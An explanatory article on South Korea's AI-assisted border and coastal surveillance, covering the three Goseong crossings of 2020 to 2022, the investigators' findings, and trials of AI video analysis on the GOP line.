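# South Korea's AI-assisted border surveillance systems and their failures

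## What does the border surveillance system consist of, and how is it meant to catch an intruder?

South Korea watches its land border with North Korea through a network of fence sensors, cameras and control rooms that the military calls the scientific guard system. A separate set of cameras and radars covers the coast. The equipment can only raise an alarm. A soldier then checks a screen, and other soldiers go out to find whoever is there. The army installed the land system along most of the border in 2015 and 2016, partly so that fewer troops could guard it. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, people crossed near Goseong, in the far northeast, before soldiers could stop them, and the military responded by using artificial intelligence (AI) to help analyze the camera images.

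### The line and the coast

The border between the two Koreas is the Military Demarcation Line (MDL). It runs through the middle of the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), a strip about four kilometres wide that has separated them since 1953. South Korea has guard posts inside the DMZ, but its main barrier is the general outpost (GOP) line, a fenced line of army positions along the zone's southern edge. Someone walking out of North Korea crosses the MDL and then about two kilometres of the DMZ before reaching the GOP fence. *An Exploratory Study on the Success Factors of the GOP Scientific Guard* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) puts the GOP line's length at about 250 kilometres and counts 11 divisions along it. Farther south is the Civilian Control Line, which civilians may pass only with permission.

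The eastern end of the line meets the sea near Goseong. The 22nd Infantry Division guards the land border and the coast there, so it depends on both sets of equipment.

### From the fence to the screen

The land system consists of cameras, a sensing fence and a control room, joined by a data network. The cameras film the fence and the ground around it day and night. Short-range cameras cover the fence, others cover the water gates and passage gates, and mid-range cameras reach farther out. Asia Economy's *The Foundation of National Security Lies in Soldiers* says the cameras are several hundred metres apart and also lists radars and thermal observation devices (TODs), which are long-range cameras that register heat. The sensing fence carries optical fibre and should set off an alarm when someone cuts or climbs it. Soldiers in the control room steer the cameras, receive the alarms and pass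 them on to neighbouring and higher units.

*Design for Improved Boundary Security System Using Multiple Complex Sensors* (Moon and Cho, 2019) describes a controller that sends infrared light through a closed loop of fibre on the fence and measures what comes back. Cutting the fibre stops the light from returning, and pulling or striking it changes the signal. A climber may barely disturb the fibre, in which case the alarm depends on a part that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS), which investigates border failures, calls the "upper detection trigger". One loose screw in this part can stop the alarm from sounding, according to JCS findings reported after the 2020 crossing in Yang's *GOP and Coastal Border Security Systems Were Both Inadequate*.

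If someone cuts the fence at night, an alarm goes immediately to the control centre of the GOP unit, according to Yang's *15.9km of Frontline Science-based Surveillance Network Not Restored*. The alarm gives the location only to within a stretch of fence, about 50 metres long on the western and central front and about 30 metres in the east. Yang's *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective*, which reports these lengths, calls this lax compared with civilian airports, where a few metres is normal. The operator then checks the camera picture for a person, an animal or a hole in the wire. If something looks wrong, the unit sends soldiers to the fence.

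An intruder can get past this arrangement if the sensor does not react, if the operator ignores the alarm, or if the operator checks the alarm and wrongly decides that nobody is there. A more sensitive fence helps with the first failure, but it may make the other two more likely if it also produces more alarms.

### Why operators had to check every alert

The cameras can raise alarms automatically through video analytics, software that detects moving objects in the picture. The older version compares successive images and reports movement when enough has changed between them. This takes little computing power but doesn't identify what moved, and Moon and Cho note that shadows and lamps are enough to disrupt it. No sensitivity setting works well either, because software that reacts to small changes also reports every swaying branch, while software that reacts only to large changes may miss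 someone crawling slowly at a distance.

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2023) report in *Efficacy analysis for the AI-based Scientific Border Security System based on Radar* that reliability was so low in practice that the soldiers on duty looked at the video and judged for themselves every time. Fog makes their job harder because an ordinary camera is of little use in it. Lee and colleagues found that one front-line division's sector had an average of 9.5 foggy days a month over five years, rising to between 16 and 28 in the summer months, with visibility at times down to 30 metres.

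The software flags possible movement but saves its operators very little work. *A Study on Object Detection in Low-Light Defense Environment* (Oh and Ma, 2024) describes soldiers watching many cameras at once, which leads to fatigue, false detections and misses. Of the 154 operators whose answers Kim and colleagues analysed, 138 were in their twenties or younger and 94 were ordinary enlisted soldiers rather than officers or sergeants.

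*차세대 해안경계시스템에 관한 연구* (이, 신 and 차, 2022), a Korean study of the next coastal guard system, reports that a person watching one video may miss up to 45 percent of the movement in it after 12 minutes and up to 95 percent after 22 minutes. The figures come from a 2014 thesis on CCTV control centres, so they should not be read as measurements of soldiers on the GOP line. They do suggest why a camera recording of an intruder is not evidence that anyone saw the intruder.

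In March 2020, two civilians entered Jeju naval base through a cut fence without setting off the camera system's motion alarm, because a replacement camera was incompatible with the rest of the equipment (Choi, *Jeju Naval Base Fence Cut Alarm Malfunction*). The cameras still filmed the pair, but the two people on watch had about 70 monitors between them and missed them.

### The coastal equipment

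The coast has no continuous GOP fence, and much of the traffic there is legitimate. Between September 2013 and December 2014, the military built a separate system along the stretches of shore it considered most open to infiltration. *A Study on Institutional Improvement Measures for Next-Generation Coastal Surveillance Operations* (이, 2025) describes overlapping layers of surveillance. Radars and TODs cover the longer distances, and CCTV cameras cover the blind spots and the water close to shore. Each device has a main sector and a shared sector, where two devices overlap and one operator can hand a target to the next. Soldiers operate the radars and TODs remotely from the coastal post's control room, which also records the images and can send them to higher headquarters.

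Detecting an intruder is often easier than recognizing one. In May 2020, eight Chinese nationals landed from a small boat at Taean, on the west coast. The Joint Chiefs of Staff later found that radar had picked up the boat six times, cameras four times and a thermal observation device three times. None of these 13 detections that morning led to a response. The radar operator did not notice the boat, soldiers who saw it on camera took it for a pleasure boat, and those watching the thermal device took the people getting out for anglers.

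이 points out that hundreds or even thousands of vessels may pass a coastal post in a day, and that operators cannot tell from a radar blip whether a vessel is suspicious. 이 and colleagues say that these operators receive only limited training within their own units, and that the infantry officers who command the posts do not get the sensor courses that intelligence officers take.

The same equipment has worked when operators interpreted the image correctly. In September 2020, army TOD operators at Busan saw two men jump from a Chinese fishing vessel several kilometres away at about 2:30 a.m., and the coast guard picked them up. The men's behaviour was odd in itself, but a small boat coming ashore in daylight among other small boats is much harder to identify as an intruder.

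### How the army came to buy the land system

Kim and colleagues trace the scientific guard system to 2005, although Asia Economy presents it as a response to a defection in 2012. Army headquarters started it as an urgent programme after a civilian crossed to the North in 2004 and a North Korean soldier came south in 2005. It was also supposed to save manpower. The plan was to spend about 100 billion won between 2007 and 2011 to equip every GOP fence.

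Kim and colleagues report that the system was tested in one division in 2006 and 2007, and that evaluators found it unfit for combat use. 이 and colleagues instead date the start of trial operation to July 2009, in the 5th Division. The first full procurement, in 2012, was also found unfit for combat use.

On the night of 2 October 2012, a North Korean soldier passed through the border fences in the 22nd Division's sector and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to give himself up. The unit first reported that a surveillance camera had spotted him. A Joint Chiefs of Staff team established that this was false, according to The Korea Times' *Military learned nothing from Cheonan sinking* (2012). The South China Morning Post reported that an official confirmed soldiers had learned of the man when he knocked. The military promised to adjust its surveillance equipment and add more to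 shrink the blind spots near the fence.

Yang reports that Samsung's security company S1 was to equip the western and central front, and an SK group company the eastern front. Both failed to meet the requirements, and evaluators rated them unsuitable. According to Yang, the military then relaxed its original performance requirements by a wide margin because commanders at the time counted the installation as a personal achievement. That motive is hard to check, and Kim and colleagues do not mention relaxed requirements. Their chronology is at least compatible with Yang's account, since they describe two failed evaluations followed by installation along most of the line in 2015 and 2016.

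### The promise and the fault record

According to Yang, the Ministry of National Defense promoted the system as a perfect one that could defend the front even with the smaller force that defence reform would leave. Asia Economy recalls the phrase "impeccable vigilance". After the two Koreas agreed in 2018 to withdraw some of the guard posts inside the DMZ, the ministry's *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020) argued that overlapping cameras and TODs along the remaining guard-post and GOP fences would cover any gaps.

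In a 2020 survey, commanders and staff officers who had used the equipment rated it effective for guarding the GOP line, above all in reducing the number of soldiers needed. Kim and colleagues discount the survey because it never defined effectiveness or satisfaction clearly enough for researchers and respondents to mean the same thing. It also measured only opinion, so it could not show how many intruders a line with fewer soldiers would catch.

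The maintenance record is harder to reconcile with what was promised. Yang reports 2,749 malfunctions and errors in the GOP system from September 2015 to August 2020, or about 1.5 a day. Moon and Cho report far more, about 5,200 faults between December 2015 and October 2018. Their period falls entirely within Yang's, so the two counts must use different definitions of a fault. They can't be added together, and neither is an update of the other. Moon and Cho also work for the defence company Hanwha Systems and were proposing a new design, so they had a reason to emphasise the old one's defects.

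The breakdown of faults lists 2,563 component failures and 1,793 breaks in the fibre. Because the fibre runs in loops, a single break or fault means that an intruder can cross 50 to 200 metres of fence without setting off a fence alarm until it is repaired. Crews can mend a clean cut fairly quickly, but when a loop fails for another reason, they cannot locate the fault and have to replace the whole loop.

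According to Yang, it emerged after the 2020 crossing that nobody had inspected the sensing fence since its installation, despite this fragility. Heavy rain in August 2020 also swept away 15.9 kilometres of the GOP fence, roughly 6 percent of the whole line, and the army had still not restored it by early November.

Even a fence in perfect working order can produce false alarms, because a bird landing on the wire or a strong wind is enough to trigger one. The JCS analysed the system between February and June 2020 and found that each GOP company had a false alarm every 4 minutes 30 seconds on average. That is about 320 a day, or well over 100,000 a year. If an operator spends half a minute checking each one, the checks take more than two and a half hours a day. A real intruder may not come for years, so operators learn to expect that any alarm is false.

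The JCS made this measurement to justify buying a second-generation replacement, then planned for 2025 at a cost of 270 billion won, so it had an incentive to report a high rate of false alarms. Yang reports this motive along with the figure, but does not say how the analysts separated false alarms from real ones or how much the rate varied between calm and windy nights. The exact interval therefore deserves some caution. But even if the true rate were a quarter of what the JCS reported, each company would still get about 80 false alarms a day.

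## What happened in the Goseong crossings, and what did investigators find?

In each of the three crossings near Goseong, military cameras or thermal devices detected the man while soldiers still had time to stop him. The 22nd Infantry Division was responsible for the area each time. The failures after detection differed from case to case, and the remedies the military announced did not always address them.

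### November 2020: a silent fence

Soldiers spotted a man near the MDL on the night of Monday, 2 November 2020. They saw him again the next day as he climbed the GOP fence, and the military raised its alert level. Troops found him on Wednesday morning about 1.5 kilometres south of the fence, some 14 hours after he crossed it. He appeared to be a civilian and said he wanted to defect, according to The Korea Times' *Military inspects security posture following North Korean's border crossing*.

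Soldiers were watching him through a TOD as he climbed, Yang reports in *Deployment of Inspection Team Related to Vietnam on the Eastern Front*. The fence sensor did not detect him. Some later accounts, including WRVO's *North Korea Defector Swims To South, Evading Border Guards For 6 Hours* (2021), wrongly describe him as undetected by anyone for all of those 14 hours. A fence alarm should have sent out the unit's five-minute standby team, but none sounded. The JCS inspectors therefore had to explain why the sensor did not raise an alarm and why troops set out late even though soldiers could see the man on a screen. The findings reported in the press deal almost entirely with the sensor.

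The JCS presented those findings on 25 November, during a press tour of a GOP unit in Inje. Reporters saw a different unit's fence from the one that had failed, though Yang writes in *Analysis Results of Defection Across the Fence Released Today* that the terrain in Inje resembles Goseong's.

According to Yang, the JCS only presumed that the loose screw in the upper detection trigger had kept the alarm from sounding. Kim, in *S. Korean military finds vulnerabilities in inter-Korean border surveillance system*, reports a second possibility from the same findings. The man may have steadied himself on one of the fence's steel pillars, so the sensors never registered a large shift in weight. An official also told reporters that any malfunction probably came from more than five years of wind and bad weather, and that the parts had not originally been faulty.

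It matters which of these explanations is right, because regular inspections, which this fence had never had, can catch a loose screw. But if the man got over by leaning on a pillar, even a fence in perfect order might fail to detect another light, agile climber. He was a former gymnast who weighed about 50 kilograms, and the fence is about three metres high. Yang recalls in *The Defector to North Korea Was a Defector from South Korea* that the authorities reportedly had him demonstrate his climb twice. The demonstrations could show that he was able to climb the fence, but not what the sensor had registered that night.

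The military promised to inspect every detector along the border, install improved ones and train soldiers better in maintenance. It is less clear whether any commander was punished for the failure. After the 2012 defection, the division, regiment and battalion commanders lost their posts. Yang's *Why Has the Disciplinary Severity for 'Swimming Defection' Changed* compares the penalties for several border failures, including those in 2012, 2019 and July 2020, but does not list November 2020. The omission suggests no senior officer was dismissed, though a gap in a newspaper's list is weak evidence.

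### February 2021: ten appearances on camera

The next man entered the water somewhere in North Korea at about 7 p.m. on 15 February 2021, wearing a diving suit and fins, and swam for about six hours. The JCS said the current had carried him south and a padded jacket under the suit had kept him warm and afloat. He was also a fisherman, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *A North Korean Defector Was Caught on Surveillance Cameras 10 Times*.

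He came ashore at 1:05 a.m. Over the next 33 minutes, four coastal cameras filmed him five times as he covered about 400 metres to a drainage conduit under the beach fence. The monitoring system in the control room sounded two alerts. The rules then required the unit to report to a higher office and send a quick-response team, according to The Korea Times' *North Korean man caught on CCTV cameras, but border guards did nothing* (2021), but it did neither. The man crawled through the conduit between 1:40 and 1:50 and walked about five kilometres south along Route 7.

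Navy cameras filmed him three more times between 4:12 and 4:14 a.m. without raising an alarm. Two minutes later he appeared on the cameras of a checkpoint on the Civilian Control Line, where a soldier noticed him. The checkpoint cameras filmed him twice, bringing the total to ten appearances, eight of which were missed.

The response was slow even after the checkpoint identified him at 4:16 a.m. The alert did not go out to the key departments until 4:47, and the division commander learned of it three minutes later. According to Yang's *Swimmer's Defection Spotted 10 Times but Missed 8 Times*, the JCS also found that the unit had not followed its manual for such situations. Troops caught the man at 7:27 a.m., more than six hours after he had landed. The Journal's *North Korean defector goes undetected for hours after swimming to South* reported that he had apparently fallen asleep.

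Accounts differ on how the operators handled the two alerts. According to a JCS official cited by WRVO, one soldier was adjusting the computer system when an alarm went off, took it for an error and ignored it. Another soldier missed the second alarm because of a work-related phone call. Yang writes in *Can the Military Remodel the 22nd Division?* that the operator judged the alert to be a false alarm with a natural cause, while Yang's report on the JCS findings says the soldiers did not notice the alerts at all. None of these versions describes anyone checking the picture again for a person, so "ignored" is the best description. An operator used to constant false alarms, like those the JCS had measured on the land fence, would have had some reason to expect another.

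The JCS concluded that the soldiers had failed to follow procedure, which seems fair for the two alerts. But those were the system's only alerts for eight missed appearances. The rest of the time, someone had to notice a small figure on a night-time screen without a prompt. It is also unclear whether the Navy cameras could raise an alarm.

The conduit was a separate failure. Railway builders had installed it, and the unit guarding the fence did not know about it, although it was 90 centimetres across and 26 metres long. The JCS found three conduits in the area that were missing from the division's list. The steel barriers in two of them were intact, but the third barrier had badly corroded. A JCS source said soldiers had not patrolled the spot because the conduits were hidden and there might be landmines. A former member of the military who knew the area rejected this in Daum News' *Cameras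 caught visitor from North, soldiers took longer*, saying that there were no undiscovered mines there and that the JCS had in effect admitted negligence.

An earlier crossing had also given the division a warning. In July 2020 another man, a defector returning to the North, left through a drainage channel on Ganghwa Island, at the western end of the border. Surveillance equipment picked him up seven times, but the sentries mistook him for debris floating in the river, according to Yang, in *Captured 7 Times on Military Surveillance Equipment During Defection to North Korea*. The military then ordered every border unit to check the barriers in its conduits by August. The 22nd Division did not carry out the checks, Daum News reports, and investigators suspected it of claiming that it had. Even an honest check might have missed this conduit, because it was not on the division's list.

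### Punishment, and the inspection of the division

On 4 March 2021 the Ministry of National Defense announced action against 24 people. It removed the division commander, whom *General ousted for security failure that allowed North Korean to defect* (Ditzler, 2021) names as Major General Pyo Chang-soo. The ministry held him directly responsible for poor coastal security and for neglecting the conduits, according to *Two-star Army general relieved of command* (The Korea Times, 2021). He went before a disciplinary committee along with the brigade commander, the current and former battalion commanders and the head of the East Sea joint operations support office. The ministry left another 18 cases, reportedly including that of one enlisted soldier, to the Ground Operations Command. Lieutenant General Kang Chang-koo, commander of the 8th Corps, which oversaw the division, got a written warning.

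Critics inside and outside the military called this a "rubber-band" standard, Yang reports in *22nd Division Commander Dismissed and 8th Corps Commander Severely Warned*. In 2019 an earlier commander of the same corps had lost his post after a small North Korean boat reached the port of Samcheok. A ministry official answered that the 2019 commander bore more responsibility because he had known about the division's negligence and had left a TOD switched off during the day.

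The ministry also sent a team to examine the division itself in early March. The 22nd appeared to have an unusually hard job. It guarded 30 kilometres of land border and 70 kilometres of coast, while other GOP divisions had 25 to 40 kilometres each. Those divisions normally kept one brigade in reserve, but the 22nd had all three of its brigades on guard. It had also lost about 1,000 troops in an earlier reduction.

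The JCS had faulted soldiers for disregarding the February alerts. A month later, the ministry's own inspectors found that ageing equipment was producing frequent false alarms, according to Yang (2021). The two findings are compatible, but the false alarms meant that discipline alone was unlikely to solve the problem.

In April the ministry decided to test AI-based surveillance where the crossings had happened and then extend it to the whole 22nd Division. It postponed the closure of the 8th Corps headquarters to mid-2023 and promised more troops for the coast. It also planned to enlarge the division's reserve battalion from about 40 soldiers to about 500. But it still went ahead with disbanding the neighbouring 23rd Division and giving part of that division's area to the 22nd, so some of the new troops would be covering the added area.

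### January 2022: the alarm worked

On 1 January 2022 a man crossed the same division's fence into the North. The ministry believed he was the gymnast from 2020, because he looked the same on camera. The gymnast had settled in the South and worked as a cleaner, and had been out of contact with the police officers responsible for him since 30 December.

A camera near the Civilian Control Line picked the man up at 12:51 p.m. Soldiers only warned him, according to Daum News' *N. Korean man redefected unnoticed although military cameras spotted him 5 times*. He reached the fence nearly six hours later. Yang's *This Man Was Able to Defect to North Korea Due to Misjudgments* puts the fence crossing at 12:51, but this appears to confuse the two sightings, since the first JCS statement, which Yang reported in *The Military Didn't Know About the Defection for 3 Hours*, placed the crossing at about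 6:40 p.m.

He climbed the fence at 6:36 p.m., and this time the alarm sounded. Six soldiers, including a platoon leader, went to the spot and checked the fence for damage. They found none, since he had climbed the fence without cutting it, and reported that nothing was wrong. They overlooked his footprints in the snow and white down from his coat on top of the wire, according to *RoK Response to DMZ Crosser Revealed as Boondoogle*, a blog post that draws on the newspaper Hankyoreh.

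Three GOP cameras had filmed him five times. The soldier watching the screens missed him, which the JCS attributed to blurred pictures and a blind spot near a guard post. The unit then replayed the recordings, but the storage server's clock was about four minutes off, so soldiers who looked up the time of the alarm saw footage from a different moment, with nobody in it. Playing a few more minutes on either side would probably have shown him. The guidelines required the unit to synchronise its clocks twice a day, and it had not done so properly.

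Yang reports that the head of the battalion's control room then closed the case without telling the battalion commander or higher headquarters. This may have been the most damaging mistake of the evening. When a TOD picked up a man inside the DMZ at 9:17 p.m., the battalion commander took him for a North Korean coming south. If the commander had known about the unexplained alarm at the southern fence less than three hours earlier, he would have had a strong hint that the man was going north.

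Direction mattered because a man heading south would have been walking towards the soldiers on the GOP line, but this man was walking away from them. Officers eventually corrected the mistake and sent troops after him again, according to Associated Press (2022), but he crossed the MDL at about 10:49 p.m. The TOD had found him near a guard post that had been empty since the 2018 withdrawals. Yang writes in *Three Reasons Why the Eastern Front Could Be Breached Again* that the absence of troops there slowed the pursuit.

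A soldier is also said to have alleged that a superior dismissed the fence alarm as a malfunction. No published source for the allegation has been found, nor has an official reply. According to the JCS, six soldiers went to the fence, and the control-room chief closed the case afterwards. The superior could still have made such a remark, but by this account the unit checked the alarm before dismissing it.

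*Collapsed discipline* (2022), a Korea Herald editorial on Daum News, blamed people: "The equipment was not the problem. Human error was." The editorial was right about the fence sensor, and a more sensitive one would have made no difference that evening. Its claim is harder to apply to the cameras, because the JCS itself said that their pictures were blurred and their coverage incomplete. The wrong clock was a technical fault, but it occurred only because soldiers had skipped a routine task.

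JCS chairman General Won In-choul apologised to lawmakers on 5 January, and the JCS promised to improve troop readiness and equipment. President Moon Jae-in called the failure "grave" and ordered a special inspection of the military's whole security posture. The reports of the JCS findings mention no punishment for any commander.

### Briefings in place of reports

The public knows these findings mainly through what officials told reporters and lawmakers. The JCS presented its 2020 findings on the press tour. In February 2021 it gave a briefing, but a spokesman declined to give Stars and Stripes a transcript (Ditzler and Chang, 2021, *South Korean military report faults border guards for overlooking North Korean defector*). The January 2022 results also came out in a briefing, and the Hankyoreh described them as interim. No full report on any of the three crossings appears to be public, so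 outsiders can't tell whether the operator in February 2021 overlooked the first alert or considered it and judged it false.

The JCS was also investigating forces in its own chain of command, so an outside review would be valuable. No audit by the Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, appears in the press coverage, but there may have been one.

The table sorts the crossings by what happened to the alarm. It leaves out the slow response after soldiers had seen the man, which contributed to all three.

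| Crossing | Sensor did not react | Alarm ignored | Alarm checked and wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Yes: the fence alarm stayed silent, although soldiers saw the man on a TOD | No alarm sounded | No alarm sounded |
| February 2021 | In part: the Navy cameras filmed the man without raising an alarm | Yes: two alerts led to no response | Possibly the first alert, if the operator looked before judging it false |
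| January 2022 | No: the fence alarm sounded | No: six soldiers went to the fence | Yes: the soldiers found no trace, and the unit replayed the wrong minutes of video |

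## How well does the AI video analysis work?

There is little public evidence on how well the AI video analysis works. In clear weather, a trial system detected and labelled most of the people who moved past it, and its radar kept working in fog and rain. But there is no public figure for how often the AI version raises false alarms. The 22nd Division has had AI cameras since December 2024, but every company that has bid for the contract to cover the whole GOP line has failed the military's tests.

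### The trial in the 22nd Division

Yang reported that the ministry's April 2021 plan was to start the trial that year in the division's "incident areas" and extend it to the whole division in 2022. The military said the software would learn from its data and sharply reduce false alarms. Four months later, Yang quoted a single anonymous military official who complained that no local officer understood what the equipment was or how it worked. Operators who don't know what an alert is based on have little reason to trust it.

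No published source shows whether the trial equipment covered the stretch of fence that the man climbed on 1 January 2022. "Incident areas" could mean the fence crossed in 2020, the beach from February 2021, or both, and the division-wide stage was only due in 2022. The JCS findings reported in the press include no mention of an AI alert. The crossing therefore doesn't prove that the AI system failed or that it was missing there.

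Seven weeks later, officials from the defence and science ministries agreed to add radar and sound sensors in one front-line division and then expand them to all guard outposts, Aju Daily reported. The science ministry would also develop laser sensors to measure distance. According to the same report, the allegation that a superior had dismissed the January fence alarm came from a soldier's Facebook post. The soldier wrote that the alarm had lasted 40 seconds and that a comrade had reported a probable human, but that the superior covered it up as a malfunction. If the post is accurate, AI labelling would not have helped much, because a person had already labelled the alarm correctly.

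The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), which buys the military's equipment, also runs a fast-track scheme that buys products companies have already developed and lets units try them out. Dominguez and Cazalet's *South Korea to deploy rail-mounted robot, AI-based surveillance systems* describes plans for two six-month trials, one of an AI system for video and sound and the other of a camera robot that runs along a rail at five metres a second. The robot can alert the control centre or sound a warning at whatever has moved. Asia Economy's *DAPA Rapid Acquisition Project Ultimately Becomes a 'Delayed Project'* reported that 16 of the scheme's 30 projects had missed the six-month delivery target.

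The most detailed results are for a radar-based system from the scheme's 2021 round, which Lee and colleagues studied at the Korea Military Academy. They do not name the division that was testing it, so it is unclear whether this was the 22nd.

### How the radar-based system works

The older cameras either scan preset areas or stay still. The trial system starts with a radar, which tells the cameras where to look.

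The radar can follow up to 255 moving objects within 500 metres. When it finds one, it sends the position to a controller, which turns two cameras towards the spot. One is an ordinary camera, and the other has both thermal and ordinary sensors. Both zoom in and follow the object, then pass their video to a computer that runs YOLO v4, an image model that finds and labels objects in a single pass over a picture. Engineers train such models on pictures that people have labelled, and the system uses separate versions for ordinary and thermal video. The result, such as "person" or "animal", appears on a screen in the control room.

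Zooming in first makes the labelling easier. A person 400 metres away may fill only a few pixels of a wide view, too few to tell them from a deer, but many more after a 36-fold zoom. The radar also has an advantage in bad weather because its waves, about five centimetres long, are far larger than fog droplets or raindrops and so lose little strength on the way.

This design still depends on the cameras for recognition. The radar can detect movement, but if neither camera can see what is moving, the model cannot label it and the decision goes back to a soldier.

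### Clear weather

In the division's trial, evaluators tested the system on clear days and nights with five kinds of movement: running, walking, walking bent over, moving in a squat and crawling. The system detected and identified more than 90 percent of subjects in every case except crawling by day, where the figure was 86.3 percent.

These are good results, and probably much better than the old picture-comparison software could have managed, though no published test compares the two. The weakest result was 86.3 percent for daytime crawling, which means the system misses about one daytime crawler in seven, and a careful intruder would be likely to crawl. Lee and colleagues took the figures from a seminar presentation by Novacos, the company that makes the system, and don't give the number of runs, the distances or the number of false alarms.

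### Fog and rain

The evaluators had not tested the system in bad weather, so Lee and colleagues did. Rain is common on the front line. In 2021 the trial division's sector had rain on eight to ten days a month on average, and on 15 or 16 days a month in summer. The team tested the system at a research centre in Yeoncheon that can make rain and fog over a 200-metre test road. In each condition, a man in combat uniform repeated the five movements over 21 runs. He ran, walked and walked bent over five times each, and squatted and crawled three times each.

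The radar detected the test subject every time, in all conditions, while the ordinary camera never did at any distance tested. The thermal camera's performance depended heavily on the weather. In artificial fog with visibility of about 30 metres, it detected him in every run at 150 metres and in none at 200 metres. In rain of 10 millimetres an hour it still worked at 130 metres, but in rain of 30 millimetres an hour its success rate fell from 100 percent at 40 metres to 33 percent at 50 and zero at 80.

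The team repeated the test with and without the radar one early November morning, in real fog with visibility of 60 to 70 metres. Without the radar, the system relied on the thermal camera alone to detect the man.

| Distance in natural fog | Thermal detection with radar on | Thermal detection with radar off |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 100% | 89% |
| 100 m | 100% | 25% |
| 110 m | 78% | 0% |
| 120 m | 33% | 0% |
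| 130 m | 63% | 0% |
| 150 m | 25% | 0% |

The most striking result, the drop from 100 to 25 percent at 100 metres, probably rests on fewer than 21 runs. No whole number of successes in 21 runs gives 25, 78 or 89 percent, but these figures do fit totals of eight or nine runs. With so few runs, a single lucky detection would add more than 11 percentage points. This may explain why the camera apparently did better at 130 metres than at 120, unless the fog thinned. The direction of the effect is still convincing, because the camera found nobody beyond 100 metres with the radar off.

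The thermal camera also performed worse in real fog than in artificial fog, even though a person could see twice as far through the real fog. The camera's reliable range fell from 150 to 100 metres. Lee and colleagues attribute this to moisture, because the artificial fog, a mixture of water, glycerol and similar liquids, was drier than real fog. The artificial rain fell in small drops of about a millimetre. Results from the artificial weather may therefore be too favourable. The radar's perfect score comes from a test road only 200 metres long, so it does not cover most of the radar's advertised 500-metre range.

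The experiment provides even less evidence about the AI. The team did not test whether the software identified the man correctly, because nobody had trained it on pictures from that site or adjusted the zoom. A run counted as a success if the radar detected him and a camera picked him up as either a person or an animal. On the GOP line, labelling a man as an animal could be the most dangerous mistake, because the alarm would reach the control room but the operator would have a reason to dismiss it.

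The team also did not measure false alarms. Software that labelled every moving object a person would not have been penalised in this experiment, but on the GOP line it would overwhelm its operators with alerts. Novacos and an institute at the academy supported the research. The team reports poor camera results plainly, but it did not test its conclusion that radar would also reduce false alarms.

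### The cameras installed in 2024

The 22nd Division's current equipment came from a separate purchase. DAPA started the project in 2022, tested equipment in 2023 and gave the contract to S1, according to DefenseMirror's *South Korea Unveils AI-Powered Surveillance System for Army Border Security* (2025). The new system combines thermal and short-wave infrared imaging with software meant to tell people from wildlife, according to Lee's *South Korean military to integrate AI in frontline surveillance*. Installation finished in December 2024, and DAPA held a ceremony at the division on 3 January 2025.

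The upgrade covered cameras and control systems in the division's GOP and coastal units. Neither DefenseMirror nor Majumdar, in *South Korea to install enhanced border surveillance systems*, mentions new sensors for the fence. If the old fibre is still there, the fence could again fail to trigger an alarm, as it did in 2020. The cameras would then provide a second chance to raise one, which they could not do reliably before.

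DAPA says the cameras work well by day, by night and in poor weather, and that they have reduced the security weaknesses caused by false alarms and ageing equipment. It has not published supporting figures. Majumdar notes that DAPA had earlier declined a request from the defence publication Janes for more information about the cameras. DAPA's claim may well be true, since replacing worn-out cameras should help even without AI. The JCS counted false alarms from the old system in 2020, and a matching count from the 22nd Division, on the same stretch and in the same season, would show how much has changed.

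If the new software removed nine in ten of the alarms that the JCS counted in 2020, a company would still get about 32 a day, or more than 11,000 a year. Operators would have far less to check, but they would still see enough false alarms to expect the next one to be false.

The system has no useful field record yet. Published accounts describe no intruder whom the new cameras caught or missed since December 2024. Crossings in other divisions' sectors would not test these cameras, and a period without crossings in the 22nd's own sector would prove little. The four crossings described above in that sector span more than nine years, so two years without one would not be unusual. Staged intrusions by soldiers would be more informative, but the military has not published any results from such exercises.

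### Why the software needs retraining

An image model that passes its acceptance test can still perform poorly later, because the images it processes in service differ from its training images. On a border fence, snow, summer undergrowth or a replacement camera could each cause this problem. In *A Study on Data Quality Inspection and Monitoring*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024) of the Defense Agency for Technology and Quality give a rare account of the problem in practice. They checked an AI system that the South Korean military was already using. They do not name the system, and they mask all the performance figures for security reasons.

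The team first had to build a fair test. Many of the pictures came from the same surroundings and were nearly identical, so the usual method of setting aside a random fifth or so for testing would have put near-copies of the training pictures into the test. The model could then have scored well by memorizing them. The team instead reserved the pictures from one area, stored them on a separate computer and later checked the training logs to confirm that nobody had used them. A fixed camera on a fence produces thousands of almost identical pictures a day, so a test of border software would need similar care.

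The manufacturer delivered the system after three rounds of training. The team added pictures from the unit that was using it, trained the model a fourth time and ran all four versions on the same test set. For one type of object, the fourth version was slightly better than the third. For another, it was about the same or slightly worse, after a steep improvement in the third round. The team suspects overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted too closely to the pictures from that round.

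Retraining is therefore necessary, but it can also make the software worse, and the only way to tell whether it helped is to use a separate test set. Retraining also takes money and staff, and the team had no dedicated budget and could only collect pictures from a limited area. There is no published information on how often S1 or the army retrains the software in the 22nd Division, or on who checks the new version before operators start relying on it.

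### The upgrade of the whole line

The Ministry of National Defense's 2022 policy plan, *6대 국방운영중점 추진계획*, placed AI surveillance of the GOP line and the coast in the first stage of military AI, which was to run until 2023. Only the smaller project has reached the field. Upgrading the whole line would replace nearly all of the existing system and cost 465.1 billion won. This upgrade appears to be the second-generation system that the JCS wanted in 2020, at a price more than 70 percent above the earlier estimate.

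DAPA has tried twice to find a supplier. Three companies reached the field tests in the 9th Division's area in 2025, and all failed. DAPA reopened the competition in March 2026 and tested two companies, which also failed, according to the Herald Business report *GOP 과학화경계 내년 예산 90% 잘려…51억만 사실상 ‘올스톱’* (전, 2026). Both 2026 bidders exceeded the limit on false alarms.

That limit is an average of five a month for every 500 metres of the sensing system. For the 22nd Division's 30 kilometres of land border, it would allow 300 a month, or about ten a day. This is not comparable with the 320 a day that the JCS counted for a single company, because DAPA counts only alarms caused by a malfunction. If an animal, wind or rain sets off the system, DAPA calls this an "unnecessary alarm" and does not count it against the bidder.

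DAPA considers a sensor that reacts to a wild boar to be working properly, so a company could pass the test even if its equipment reported every boar. That standard is reasonable for testing a sensor, but for the operator these are still false alarms, which the AI is supposed to filter out.

The failures are also limited evidence against AI video analysis. The military usually uses "sensing system" for the fibre on the fence and "monitoring system" for the cameras. If DAPA uses the terms this way, the 2026 bidders failed because of their fence sensors, and the result is little indication of whether their software can distinguish people from deer. 전 does not report how the cameras performed. The tests also ran only from June to November, so they did not cover winter conditions at the front.

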